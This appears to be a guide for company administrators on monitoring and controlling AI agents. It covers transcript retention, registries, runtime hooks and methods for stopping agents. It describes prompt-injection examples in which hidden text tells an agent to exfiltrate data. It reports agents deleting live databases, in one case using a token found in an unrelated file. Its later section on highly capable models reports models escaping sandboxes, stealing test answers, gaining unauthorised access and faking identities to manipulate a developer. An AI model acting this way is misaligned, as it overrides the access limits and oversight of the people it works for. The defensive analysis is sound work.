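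Software can help by finding the earlier material that best accounts for an action, such as the email where the agent first saw the prices. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes one such method, tested on simulated sessions. It warns that the links it finds between actions and earlier material are evidence from the visible history, and that they don't establish what caused the action inside the model or which person is responsible. A manager who wants to discipline the analyst would need more evidence than these links.

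### Who reads the records?

Someone also has to read the transcripts. *Visibility*, Anthropic's training material for administrators, says that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". It advises companies to turn on the Compliance API before employees get access, because they can't fill gaps in the records later, and to send the records to a team that already reviews security logs.

It is unclear how much agent activity companies review. Surveys of agent use cover adoption and approval habits, and a provider's list of monitoring products shows what companies could buy rather than what their staff read. A rough calculation suggests that they review only a small share. If 1,000 employees each run five sessions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes per session, reading everything would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers.

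Reading a random 1% would take only two and a half hours. But if 5 of the 5,000 daily sessions contained a serious problem, the sample would include one of them about once every 20 working days. Random samples can show how employees generally use an agent, but they are a poor way to catch rare mistakes. For those, companies need automatic alerts that flag sessions for a person to read, such as any in which an agent opens a confidential file and then emails someone outside the company. Most records will probably go unread until something goes wrong, so it matters a great deal how long the company keeps them.

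### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or judging whether people qualify for credit, and AI in some regulated products. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A company would not normally have this duty for an agent that writes customer reports, but it could if it had the same agent rank job applicants.

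These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

A company that will be covered should check its retention settings before then. Anthropic keeps local session transcripts for six years by default, but a customer can shorten this to as little as 30 days, and lengthening the period later doesn't restore expired transcripts. Transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud have no default retention period, and some disappear when an employee deletes the chat that started the session. If these transcripts are among the logs the company must keep, it would have to export them before they are deleted.

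Older laws can apply sooner because they depend on the type of data or business, not on whether AI is used. US brokers must keep many of their business communications for years, and Hadrius, which Anthropic lists as a partner, sells such firms an archive for Claude conversations (*Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*). US health-privacy rules require hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, so a hospital whose agents read patient files must review the logs as well as store them.

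## Which agent activity happens beyond the managed computer?

Device management, application control and EDR all depend on software the company has installed on an endpoint. When an agent runs somewhere else, the administrator has to rely on the settings and records that the agent's host provides. If the analyst from the earlier example started the customer report on a laptop and then handed it to a cloud session, the EDR sensor would record only the first few minutes of the work.

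### One product under several policies

A developer can send a Claude Code task to the cloud with one command-line option. According to Anthropic, the cloud machine then copies the project from GitHub rather than from the laptop. It therefore lacks the developer's sign-in keys, which the company's deny rule was meant to protect. But if someone has uploaded a ".env" file containing passwords to GitHub, the cloud machine copies that too, and a deny rule delivered through Intune doesn't apply on that machine.

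To cover these sessions, the company also has to put the rule in Anthropic's admin console. It has to copy its other rules there or turn on merging, so that those rules still apply on the laptops.

The table shows what reaches each kind of session, based on Anthropic's documentation. "Console policy" means Claude Code's managed settings from the admin console, and "device policy" means the same settings from device management or a local file. The transcripts are those Enterprise customers can retrieve through the Compliance API. Claude Tag is an agent that employees call from Slack.

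| Where the session runs | Console policy | Device policy | Transcript | Company's EDR sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a company laptop | Yes | By default, only if the console delivers none | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Code in a cloud environment the company hosts | Yes | Only a file built into the machine, with the same default | No | If the company installs one |
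| Cowork on a company laptop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and inside its virtual machine in beta |
| Cowork on a laptop, entirely in a virtual machine | No | No | Yes | In beta |
| Cowork in Anthropic's cloud | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Tag in Anthropic's cloud | No | No | Yes | No |

The console policy applies to Claude Code in the cloud but not to Cowork in the cloud, so an administrator who has tested a rule in one can't assume it works in the other. Of the two, only Cowork leaves a transcript for the company.

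Cowork has its own settings in the console, including a switch for cloud sessions. Anthropic turns these sessions on by default for the Team plan and off for the Enterprise plan. Team customers also don't get transcripts, so the companies that probably have the fewest IT staff start with the most exposure and the fewest records. Administrators can also restrict which websites Cowork's code may contact, but those limits don't cover its web search, its page-fetching tool or MCP servers.

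A company can avoid part of this problem by supplying the remote machine. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* announced the general release of Agent 365 and a preview of Windows 365 for Agents, which gives agents cloud PCs that administrators manage through Intune, much as they manage employees' laptops. The preview was available only in the United States when it launched in May 2026.

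### Agents that staff build

Tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio let employees build an agent from instructions, data sources and connections to other services, with little or no programming. The agent runs on Microsoft's servers, so it won't appear in an inventory of installed applications. But the employer already administers the platform, so these agents are among the easiest to find of those that run outside employees' computers.

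Agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's developer platform Foundry and the Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot join Agent 365 automatically, according to Microsoft's *Connect existing agents*. Microsoft says security staff can then search Defender for each agent's sign-in method, tools and data sources. For example, they could look for any agent that reads the sales database and can be used without signing in. Administrators can also restrict Copilot Studio agents to approved web destinations.

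Administrators get much less information from an agent that a developer builds directly on a model provider's platform. For Anthropic's developer platform, the Compliance API returns events such as the creation of a key or the download of a file, but Anthropic says it doesn't return prompts or answers. If a company using the agent wants those, the developer has to build the logging into the agent.

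The available counts of staff-built agents come from Microsoft, which sells both the tools for building agents and a registry for them, Agent 365. In October 2025, according to the trade publication Reworked, Microsoft said customers had built more than 3 million agents with SharePoint and Copilot Studio. In November 2026, it said organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May.

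The first figure counts agents built with two products and the second counts registrations from many sources, so the difference between them doesn't show seventeenfold growth. Registration is also automatic for much of Microsoft's own range, so the 50 million could include many experiments that somebody tried once. Neither figure shows how many agents people use, or how many do anything riskier than answer questions about a folder of documents.

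### Agents inside purchased software

When an employee uses an agent built into purchased software, the laptop's sensor may record only a browser visiting a familiar website.

A company's existing settings may not cover every agent from a maker it already knows. Claude also comes as an add-in for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from a company that sells AI monitoring, notes that the add-in has separate administrator controls and that Cowork's settings don't affect it. Turning off Cowork therefore doesn't turn off Claude in Excel.

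The Compliance API normally returns transcripts from these add-ins. But Anthropic says that in organisations that have turned on its configuration for US health-privacy rules, the API returns only Cowork and Claude Code sessions from employees' computers. A hospital could therefore have transcripts of its programmers' work but not of other staff's use of Claude in spreadsheets.

Microsoft offers ready-made links between other suppliers' agents and Agent 365. Microsoft's *Third party agents* lists 23 partners, including Box, Canva and Zendesk, whose agents appear in the admin center and send it records of their activity. Five of the links are marked "coming soon", including the one for Egnyte, a file-storage company that Microsoft's May announcement had named among the partners whose agents were fully configured.

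Most of the descriptions concern agents that employees use through Teams or Outlook. The link may not cover AI features that employees use on the supplier's own website.

Microsoft's list has 23 products, and other suppliers can connect theirs through its development kit, but a large company uses far more software than that. Cisco's customers averaged 730 cloud services a decade ago. If a tenth of those had an agent today, that would be 73 products, about three times as many as Microsoft lists. For products that aren't connected, an administrator depends on the supplier's own settings and logs. Before renewing a contract, it makes sense to ask whether the company can switch the agent off and export a record of its actions.

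### Connections that employees grant

An employee can also give an outside service direct access to company data. Suppose a salesperson signs up for a web-based AI assistant and connects a work mailbox to it. The company directory displays a request for approval and, once the salesperson accepts, issues a token to the assistant's servers. Those servers can then fetch mail directly from the mail service until the token expires or someone revokes it.

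After the click, the messages travel from one company's servers to another's without passing through the laptop, so DLP software on the laptop can't inspect them. The assistant can keep reading mail at night, while the salesperson is on holiday, or long after the salesperson has forgotten about the assistant.

The company can still find evidence of the connection in its directory, which lists the permission and who granted it, and in its mail service, which can log the assistant's requests. Administrators can also require IT approval before any outside service gets access. This is probably the best control for this kind of agent, because it works before any data has moved and on any device the employee uses. But it also creates a queue of requests, and slow approvals are one reason people turned to shadow IT.

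Approved agents have similar connections, which Anthropic calls connectors. By default, Cowork users must approve a connector's tools in each task unless the connector labels them as read-only. Most custom connectors lack these labels, so employees have to approve even harmless look-ups. This is the safer default, though people who see many pointless prompts may stop reading them.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the connections that employees have granted to outside AI services. A company can count its own from the directory's list, and that count would be more useful than an industry average.

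### Browser agents in a signed-in session

A browser agent is partly visible from the laptop. Cowork can use a browser built into its desktop app or, through an extension, the employee's own Chrome. In both cases the traffic comes from the employee's computer, even if the employee gives instructions from a phone. The company's proxy can therefore record which sites the agent visits, and the EDR sensor can record the browser. Changes the agent makes on a website are visible mainly to the website's owner.

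In both browsers, Anthropic blocks a list of high-risk sites and automatically checks each action. These checks can use a screenshot of the page, and Anthropic may keep a copy. The screenshot includes any customer file shown on the page, which a company should consider when deciding which sites the agent may open.

Administrators can switch each browser off separately. They should also check the default approval mode for tasks. On the Enterprise plan, most new Cowork tasks ask the employee to approve actions, but tasks started from Cowork's side panel in Chrome begin in a mode that approves actions automatically unless an administrator changes the default. Cowork's limits on network destinations don't apply to the Chrome extension, so a company that relies on them to keep the agent off certain sites also needs a browser policy.

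### Personal phones and computers

A device policy and an EDR sensor work on a company laptop whichever account the employee signs in with, while console policies and transcripts depend on the account. This difference matters most when employees use their own devices.

If a developer uses Claude Code on a private laptop with a company account, the company still gets a transcript. The console policy also applies, though Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* acknowledges that it is weaker on unmanaged devices. The laptop has no device policy or company sensor.

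When someone uses a private account on a company laptop, the device policy and the sensor still work, but the console policy does not apply and the company has no transcripts. Administrators can prevent this by using the device policy to restrict which organisation's accounts Claude Code accepts. They can also restrict accounts at the network level with Anthropic's Tenant Restrictions feature.

Automated jobs can also fall outside the company's rules for employees, even when no private account is involved. A job that signs in with a key from Anthropic's developer console gets the policy of the organisation that owns the key. Anthropic treats that organisation as separate from the company's Team or Enterprise organisation, whose rules cover employees.

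When an employee uses a private account on a private device, the company has neither set of controls and can only control the data. The directory can block unmanaged devices from opening company mail and files, which keeps most of that material away from any agent on them. Some companies will find this too strict, particularly if employees read work email on their own phones.

When an employee uses an agent from a phone, the agent usually runs somewhere else. An employee using Cowork on a phone is directing a session in Anthropic's cloud or work on a desktop computer. On the Enterprise plan, employees can do this only if an owner of the company's Claude account has turned it on. The company's choice of accounts and cloud settings therefore matters more than its phone management software.

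### How registries try to close the gap

A registry is a central list of agents, with details such as each agent's owner, permissions and host. Microsoft's own platforms add their agents to Agent 365's registry automatically, partners' products add theirs through the links described above, and Defender and Intune add agents they find on endpoints.

Agent 365 can use *registry sync* to copy the details of agents on other companies' clouds into the registry. According to Microsoft, the preview version supports Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. To start a sync, an administrator chooses a platform and a region and enters credentials for the platform.

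Importing agents works only for platforms and accounts that the administrator knows about. If a marketing team has its own Amazon account, or runs agents in a region nobody selected for import, those agents don't appear. According to Microsoft's instructions, administrators can choose to import agents automatically, but scheduled syncs won't be available until a future release. A new agent could therefore be missing until an administrator next runs a sync manually.

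The registry's credentials for Amazon and Google also include permission to delete agents. Cloud Wars reported that deletion would be the first action available, if the other platform supports it. Microsoft said in May that starting and stopping agents would follow.

*Quarantine* is a milder measure for agents the company hasn't approved. Microsoft says administrators can hide such an agent from users and block it from connecting to other agents or company resources. Microsoft can do this for resources behind its own directory. An agent on another company's servers could presumably keep running with any data it had already copied, but it would lose access to new mail and files, which would make many agents useless.

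In November 2025, Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025) promised IT leaders a "complete inventory" of the agents in their organisation and said that shadow agents would join the registry "soon". Shadow agents on endpoints were added in July 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally*. The registry now shows each local agent's publisher, the number of devices that have it and the date of the last scan. Scanning laptops will not find an unapproved agent on an unconnected cloud service.

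Defender's documentation offers a query for "all" AI agents in an organisation, but the query returns only those registered with Agent 365. A manager could easily read the result as a complete list.

Registration can also determine whether an agent works. When Microsoft replaced an older registration interface, its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through the old one would stop functioning unless someone registered them again by 15 June 2026. This gives administrators control over agents that rely on the registry, but not over agents that never registered. A careless deadline could therefore shut down approved agents while shadow agents keep running.

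### What cloud discovery misses

A company can find a cloud agent without being able to see what it does. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Discovery Limitations* describes this limit in the vendor's own product, Prisma AIRS, which looks for agents in a company's cloud accounts. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the first release shows which models, data sources and tools an agent has, but it can't read the logs that record their use. An administrator could learn that an agent can query the customer database, but not whether it has done so.

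On Amazon's cloud, the product can read the logs, but they don't identify an agent's version. If two versions share a model, a tool or a data source, the product shows each one's activity under both. If a company is testing a new version of its support agent while the old one still answers customers, a faulty series of requests by the test version would also appear in the old version's record, and an administrator might switch off the wrong agent. The first release also provides no information about threats.

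These are limits of one product at an early stage, and Palo Alto Networks may have fixed some of them since. But the second would be hard for any outside product to fix, because Amazon's logs don't include the missing detail.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 experts about how outside observers could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They found that many of the most informative traces are in records that only providers hold, such as internal logs of requests to a model, and that outsiders can observe less as an agent moves from the cloud to a local machine.

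A company's own administrators can observe a local agent on a managed laptop better than almost anyone else, but they depend on the provider once the agent moves to the cloud. No single observer has a good view of the agent in both settings.

### Can one registry cover most agents?

Microsoft argues that companies can manage agents through a single registry, just as they already manage thousands of employees through one directory. Each agent gets an identity, an owner and limited permissions, and IT, security staff and managers all work from the same list. The registry's growth is some evidence for this approach. It has connected to more platforms since the first preview, which covered only Amazon and Google, and it added local agents within a year of the original announcement.

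The opposing view is that coverage ends where another company runs the agent. *Microsoft Agent 365: What It Can't Do (Yet)*, by Ragnar Heil, an outside expert with Microsoft's "MVP" award, recommends the product for agents that act on an employee's behalf and for keeping a central list of agents. But Heil says it does not yet cover autonomous agents, shadow agents or older Copilot Studio agents. These exclusions are partly out of date, since the registry now includes shadow agents on endpoints. Microsoft also listed support for agents that work behind the scenes with their own access as generally available in May.

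The two sides partly mean different things by coverage. A company that uses mostly Microsoft products could plausibly get most of its agents onto one list. But for an agent synced from another company's platform, the entry may be only a name and a description. Recording that agent's actions or stopping it requires the other company's cooperation, however much Microsoft improves its own product.

A high percentage of registered agents would also be poor reassurance if the few missing ones had the widest access. One unregistered assistant with a token for the finance director's mailbox matters more than fifty registered agents that answer questions about the holiday policy. An administrator with limited time should therefore probably start with the directory's list of granted permissions and the logs of the most sensitive systems. An outside agent needs an account or token to fetch company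 data, even if it isn't registered.

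## Can administrators stop an approved agent that does the wrong thing?

A valid token can authorize harmful requests as well as useful ones. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system processed it like any other, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side of the story.

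Most tools available to administrators check an account, an action and a target against a list of permissions, then allow or block the action regardless of its purpose. An analyst who is allowed to delete old files in the sales folder can usually delete current ones too, and companies rely on the analyst's judgement to prevent that. When an agent works with the analyst's permissions, companies also rely on the agent's judgement, or on somebody stopping it in time.

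### Ways to stop an agent

The employee who started an agent can usually interrupt it, but may not be watching. Administrators have four main methods of their own.

| Method | What it stops | What may continue | Effect on the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | The agent's loop on that laptop | Programs the agent started separately, scheduled jobs, requests that other services have already accepted | Loses the session |
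| Isolate the laptop | Almost all of its network traffic | Commands that work on local files, agents with a local model | Can't work online |
| Revoke credentials | New sign-ins and, sooner or later, requests from that account | Work on local files, requests with tokens that are still valid | Loses access too, if the agent shares the account |
| Refuse an action through a hook | One action, before it happens | The rest of the session | Sees a refusal |

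An administrator can end a process remotely through the EDR sensor. If the agent has started a long script as a separate program, the administrator has to find and end that as well. The sensor makes this easier by recording which process started each program.

Isolation cuts a laptop off from everything except the security service. It stops most local agents quickly, because they can't choose a next action without their remote model. But a command that is already deleting local files will still finish.

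Revoking credentials is the main way to stop a cloud agent. The directory can stop issuing new tokens immediately, but some services accept an existing token until it expires, often after about an hour. The directory also can't revoke tokens it didn't issue. The PocketOS token came from Railway, so somebody would have had to revoke it there.

When an agent works through an employee's delegated access, revoking that access usually locks out the employee too, which makes administrators hesitate. Separate agent identities are an improvement because an administrator can close the agent's account and leave the employee's open. The controls that Microsoft announced in November 2026 are meant to do the same for local agents.

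Defender can take some of these steps automatically. For example, if an attacker has tricked a developer into giving access and could misuse the developer's coding agent, Defender can disable the compromised GitHub account and end its sessions. Microsoft says that a Defender feature that looks for exposed credentials an attacker might reuse has been generally available since March 2026. Both features look for signs of an intruder, so they may not detect an approved agent that makes a mistake while using its own credentials in the normal way.

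All the methods except the hook also depend on someone, or some program, noticing the problem while there is still something left to save. For an agent that does damage at a steady rate, the loss is roughly:

items lost = items per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's allegation that Claude Code had deleted the files. That would be about 466 files per second. A security analyst who took five minutes to read an alert and end the process would have been more than three minutes too late. Automatic responses are faster. Microsoft says that Defender stops ransomware attacks in 30 seconds on average, but at 466 files per second the agent would have deleted about 14,000 files by then. Security software can also recognize ransomware by its well-known patterns, whereas an agent deleting a developer's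 files may look like the developer tidying up.

The PocketOS deletion was a single request, so there was nothing to interrupt. Protecting against this kind of damage requires a control that applies before the action or makes the action reversible.

### How Defender inspects an agent's actions

In June 2026, Microsoft released a preview of *runtime protection*, which uses hooks to check what a local agent reads and does while it works. The agent's software passes text to Defender at three points in the loop, and Defender scans it before the agent continues. In the analyst's task from earlier, the steps would be as follows:

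1. *User prompt.* The analyst asks for a report on a customer, and Defender scans the request.
2. *Tool call.* The model proposes searching six months of email. Defender scans the proposed call before the tool carries it out.
3. *Tool result.* The mail service returns the messages, and Defender scans them too. Suppose one message contains hidden text that tells the agent to send the company's price list to an outside address. This scan is the first chance to catch it.

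If the scan of the result misses the hidden text, Defender can still catch the attack when the model proposes sending the price list, because that is a new tool call. In a similar example from Microsoft, a coding agent opens a documentation page containing hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and post it to a website. Defender blocks the attempt before any data leaves the laptop.

Defender's response to a detection depends on the mode an administrator has chosen. In block mode, Defender stops the action, and the employee sees a message in the agent's window and a Windows notification. The security team gets an alert with a severity rating and a list of the processes involved. In audit mode, the action goes ahead and the team gets an alert marked as informational. Defender's tamper protection also covers this setting, so an ordinary program shouldn't be able to switch it off.

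In its set-up guide, Microsoft advises companies to start in audit mode on a few machines and review the alerts for one or two weeks before extending it to more. This is sensible because, with so many scans, even rare false alarms add up. If 1,000 employees each have an agent that makes 100 tool calls a day, and Defender scans every call and every result, it performs about 200,000 scans a day. One false alarm in 10,000 scans would mean 20 wrongly blocked actions a day. Microsoft's guide gives no false-alarm rate, so a company has to measure its own.

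An ordinary EDR sensor can also detect some consequences of a prompt injection. But *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* points out that without hooks, Defender gets its information later and with less context. For instance, it might record that a program read a password file and then opened a connection, but not the web page that caused these actions.

The preview supported only two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line program, and only on Windows computers that received test versions of Defender's updates. As with discovery, Microsoft's antivirus software had to be in active mode. Intune had no ready-made policy for the feature, so administrators had to distribute a script. In an independent analysis, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, Miller (2026) called the range of protected agents "narrow but important" and noted that users would need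 the higher of Defender's two licence levels.

Microsoft has since removed some of these limits. Local protection was still in preview in July, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365*. On 17 November, Microsoft announced that it was generally available on Windows and listed OpenClaw and the chat function of ChatGPT's desktop app among the supported agents, along with the original two. Defender can still block far fewer agents than the more than 50 agents and MCP servers it can discover. It can't provide this protection for an agent without hooks, such as a short home-made script.

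### What runtime protection doesn't look for

Runtime protection for local agents mainly targets prompt injection. Microsoft's overview also mentions "dangerous actions", but its explanation of what the feature detects covers only malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood a request, the scan may have no malicious text to find.

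Microsoft says that a broader set of checks for agents managed through Agent 365 also helps against unsafe tool use, exposed credentials and unusual patterns of activity. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that agents built in Copilot Studio get a similar inspection of each tool call before it runs. It is less clear how well these checks recognise an honest mistake. An unsafe call to delete a live database may have almost the same text as a routine call to delete a test copy.

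A company can write its own hooks for such cases. For example, a hook could block any command that names the live database, or hold every deletion until a person approves it. These rules don't depend on detecting an attack, so they can catch mistakes too.

But a hook receives only the tool call, not its effects. If an agent deletes 48,000 files one by one with its file tool, a hook can count the calls and stop the agent after the first hundred. If the agent deletes the whole folder with one shell command, the hook receives only that command. The storage system then has to limit the number of deletions, or system-level restrictions have to keep the agent out of the folder.

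### Four incidents at work

The PocketOS incident is the best documented of the recent cases because the customer and the hosting provider both published accounts. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It found a token for the deletion in a file unrelated to the task.

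The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately.

Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion had also erased the backups on the same volume, and that the latest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway says the backups only appeared to be gone. It recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. The disruption had lasted about 30 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

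Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (in English, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that in July a developer's agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the danger of unlimited rights.

In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server and that months of work were lost. Landymore (2026) identifies the programme as a Swedish reality competition in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Both articles use the word "reportedly", so this case deserves less weight than the PocketOS case. If the account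 is right, the producers can't have had a usable copy elsewhere.

The March 2026 incident at Meta involved an agent's advice rather than a deletion. The Information, which saw Meta's internal incident report, wrote that an engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and that the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, the advice was wrong, an employee followed it, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

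The table sets out which controls could plausibly have helped in each case, judging by the public accounts.

| Incident | Prevent | Notice | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token valid only for the staging environment | A log of deletions, though only afterwards | Delayed deletion, and recent backups that the token can't delete |
| Developer's database | A test login with no rights on the live database | A hook that flags commands naming the live database | More frequent backups |
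| Television season | Read-only access to finished edits | An alert for mass deletion | A copy on a separate system |
| Meta | Approval for each post, and a second person's check before a change to access rights | An alert when access to sensitive data widens | Narrower access to the data, and a quick way to undo the change |

Administrators could have taken nearly all the measures under "Prevent" and "Limit" before agents existed. Runtime protection against prompt injection isn't in the table because none of the four accounts mentions an injection. It may well stop other incidents, but a company that bought it and left an unrestricted token on a developer's laptop would still be exposed to an incident like the one at PocketOS.

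Meta's case also shows the limits of approval, since the engineer might have read the agent's answer, found it convincing and posted it anyway. Ending the agent's process after the answer was on the forum would have achieved nothing, because a person carried out the harmful step using their own access rights. A better safeguard would have been to have a second person review the change at the system holding the data.

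Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the AI security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. We can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many agents are in use, and companies have good reasons not to disclose incidents they manage to repair. Still, the count suggests that accidents are a regular part of using agents and that companies should plan for them as well as for attacks.

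### Is an agent like an insider?

Companies have long had to deal with trusted people who misuse their access or make expensive mistakes. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published on 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive argues that they should treat AI models in the same way (Nadella, 2026). He reasons that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, as engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code. He adds that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, even if it isn't malicious.

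Nadella therefore concludes that the controls on a model's access and actions "must sit outside the model". He links this to a security principle from the 1970s that whatever enforces a program's permissions must be beyond that program's reach. He accepts that models can usefully test and check one another, but warns that a company could end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

Nadella proposes seven rules, including an emergency brake, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Free Press Journal's *Assume AI Models Are Compromised* also lists tamper-proof logs, independent audits and the disclosure of failures. Microsoft sells many of the products a company would buy to follow this advice, which is a reason to check the argument but hardly a reason to reject it.

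Much of the comparison holds. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of banks, which don't let a brilliant new analyst sign for the treasury account. Neely argues that ability and authority are separate questions, and that most companies settle both for an agent with a single click. The PocketOS token fits this description well. Nobody had decided that a coding agent should be able to delete the live database, but it could because a token with that power was on the laptop.

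The comparison is weaker on speed, because insider-risk programmes typically look for behaviour that develops over days or weeks, such as an employee who starts downloading customer lists after resigning. An agent that handles several hundred files a second can finish before anyone has looked at the first alert. The emergency brake is therefore mostly useful for long tasks and problems that repeat.

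Thousands of agent sessions may run on the same model and share its weaknesses, whereas employees make different mistakes at different times. At the company from earlier, with 5,000 agent sessions a day, a new version of the model that mishandles one session in 1,000 would cause five incidents a day, perhaps in five departments that don't know about one another's incidents. An attacker's text that fools the model may also work on every agent that reads it. An administrator who finds one bad session should therefore be ready to pause every agent that uses the same model, which is rarely necessary in insider programmes.

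A company also cannot deter an agent. Fear of dismissal, prosecution or a colleague's bad opinion keeps many people from misusing their access, but an agent has no job to lose. The employee who runs the agent can lose theirs, so some deterrence remains, but only if the records show what the employee asked for and approved. Under delegated access, the records often lack this information.

Abdelwahab adds that people generally know why they are running a command, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. In this account, an agent may also keep going after a serious mistake and make things worse, when a person who noticed the mistake would tend to stop and ask for help. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly says that when agents repair failing services, one wrong decision can lead to further harmful actions. The comparison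 is partly fair, but it gives people too much credit, since tired engineers also delete the wrong database and panic. Railway also had an interest in emphasising the agent's part, because its own system had allowed an immediate deletion.

In other ways an agent is easier to manage than an employee. A company can test it on hundreds of practice tasks before giving it real work, and record every tool call. It can also take away most of the agent's permissions without offending anyone, and stop it in the middle of a task. The company can grant narrow permissions for each task, so the agent doesn't need the broad access that people accumulate as they move between jobs. The insider view is therefore a good guide to permissions and logs. But companies that adopt it should be stricter with agents than with staff, and shouldn't count on having time to react.

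### Would the controls hold against a very capable model?

So far the harm has come from mistakes or from an outsider's instructions. A model that acts against its instructions and can get through a company's defences on its own would be harder to stop. The PocketOS agent did something mildly similar when its credentials failed and it looked for others, though nothing suggests it meant to bypass a control.

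More serious examples occurred in the summer of 2026, during tests by AI developers. TechTarget reports that two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went undetected for months. In another test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an internet connection the testers had left open by mistake to search for the answers instead of solving the problem.

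The agents in these cases were doing different work from an office agent that writes customer reports. OpenAI's models, for example, were working on a cybersecurity challenge, which came close to requiring them to break into systems. But the testers had built the environments specifically to contain the models, and most companies do less to contain an agent on a laptop. In several cases the model needed only an accidental opening, such as a configuration error, and company networks have many of these.

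A capable model may also try to manipulate people. TechTarget describes an August report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model created fake online identities to help persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Requiring a second person's approval might have helped at Meta, but it is a weaker safeguard against a model that tries to deceive that person.

The controls wouldn't all fail together. Managed settings and hooks depend on the agent's own software, so they are the easiest to get around for a model that tries. A sandbox or an EDR sensor is harder to get around, but an unknown flaw in the operating system could let a capable model take control of the laptop. File servers and databases enforce their permissions on another machine, so the model would need a second flaw or somebody else's credentials to get past them. A company that worries about this case should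 put its most important limits on those other machines.

Administrators can use restricted rights and backups to limit the damage an agent does without knowing why it does the wrong thing. An agent that has only a token for the staging environment can't use it to delete the live database, whether the agent is confused, following a prompt injection or pursuing some aim of its own. In all three cases, administrators can restore the data from a backup kept under a separate account that the agent can't reach. Railway's rule for redesigning its service was to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

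Preparing to restore from backups is probably the best use of a small IT department's time, but it works better for some kinds of harm than for others. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall a customer list that has left the company or an email that a client has already read. Backups also help less with small, wrong changes to a database that nobody notices for months, because the newer backups will contain them too.

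Restricting an agent's rights protects a system only as long as the agent can't get around the restrictions. A model that can break out of an isolated test environment can sometimes obtain rights that nobody gave it. To protect itself from such a model, a company needs backups that no account on its ordinary network can delete, and people who respond to alerts. It also has reason to keep some systems out of reach of any agent.

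## What do these controls cost, and what new risks do they bring?

The logs and alerts that a company uses to supervise its agents also collect information about its employees. A transcript of the analyst's session shows what the agent did, but also when the analyst was working, what they found difficult and anything private they mentioned, such as a request for help with a letter about sick leave. Canale and Soulis point out that even an hourly scan of which agent each person is running adds up to a timeline of when that person uses it.

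### Monitoring under European and US law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include information that doesn't name anyone. Canale and Soulis's detector can send administrators a report that contains only the names of tools. But a laptop usually belongs to one person, so Canale and Soulis advise companies to treat the report as personal data.

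An employer needs a legal basis before it collects any data. For security monitoring, this is typically its legitimate interest in protecting its systems, which it must weigh against its employees' interests. Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks, so they need another. Consent is valid only if people are free to refuse, and few employees feel free to refuse their employer. They could also withdraw consent later, which would leave gaps in the records.

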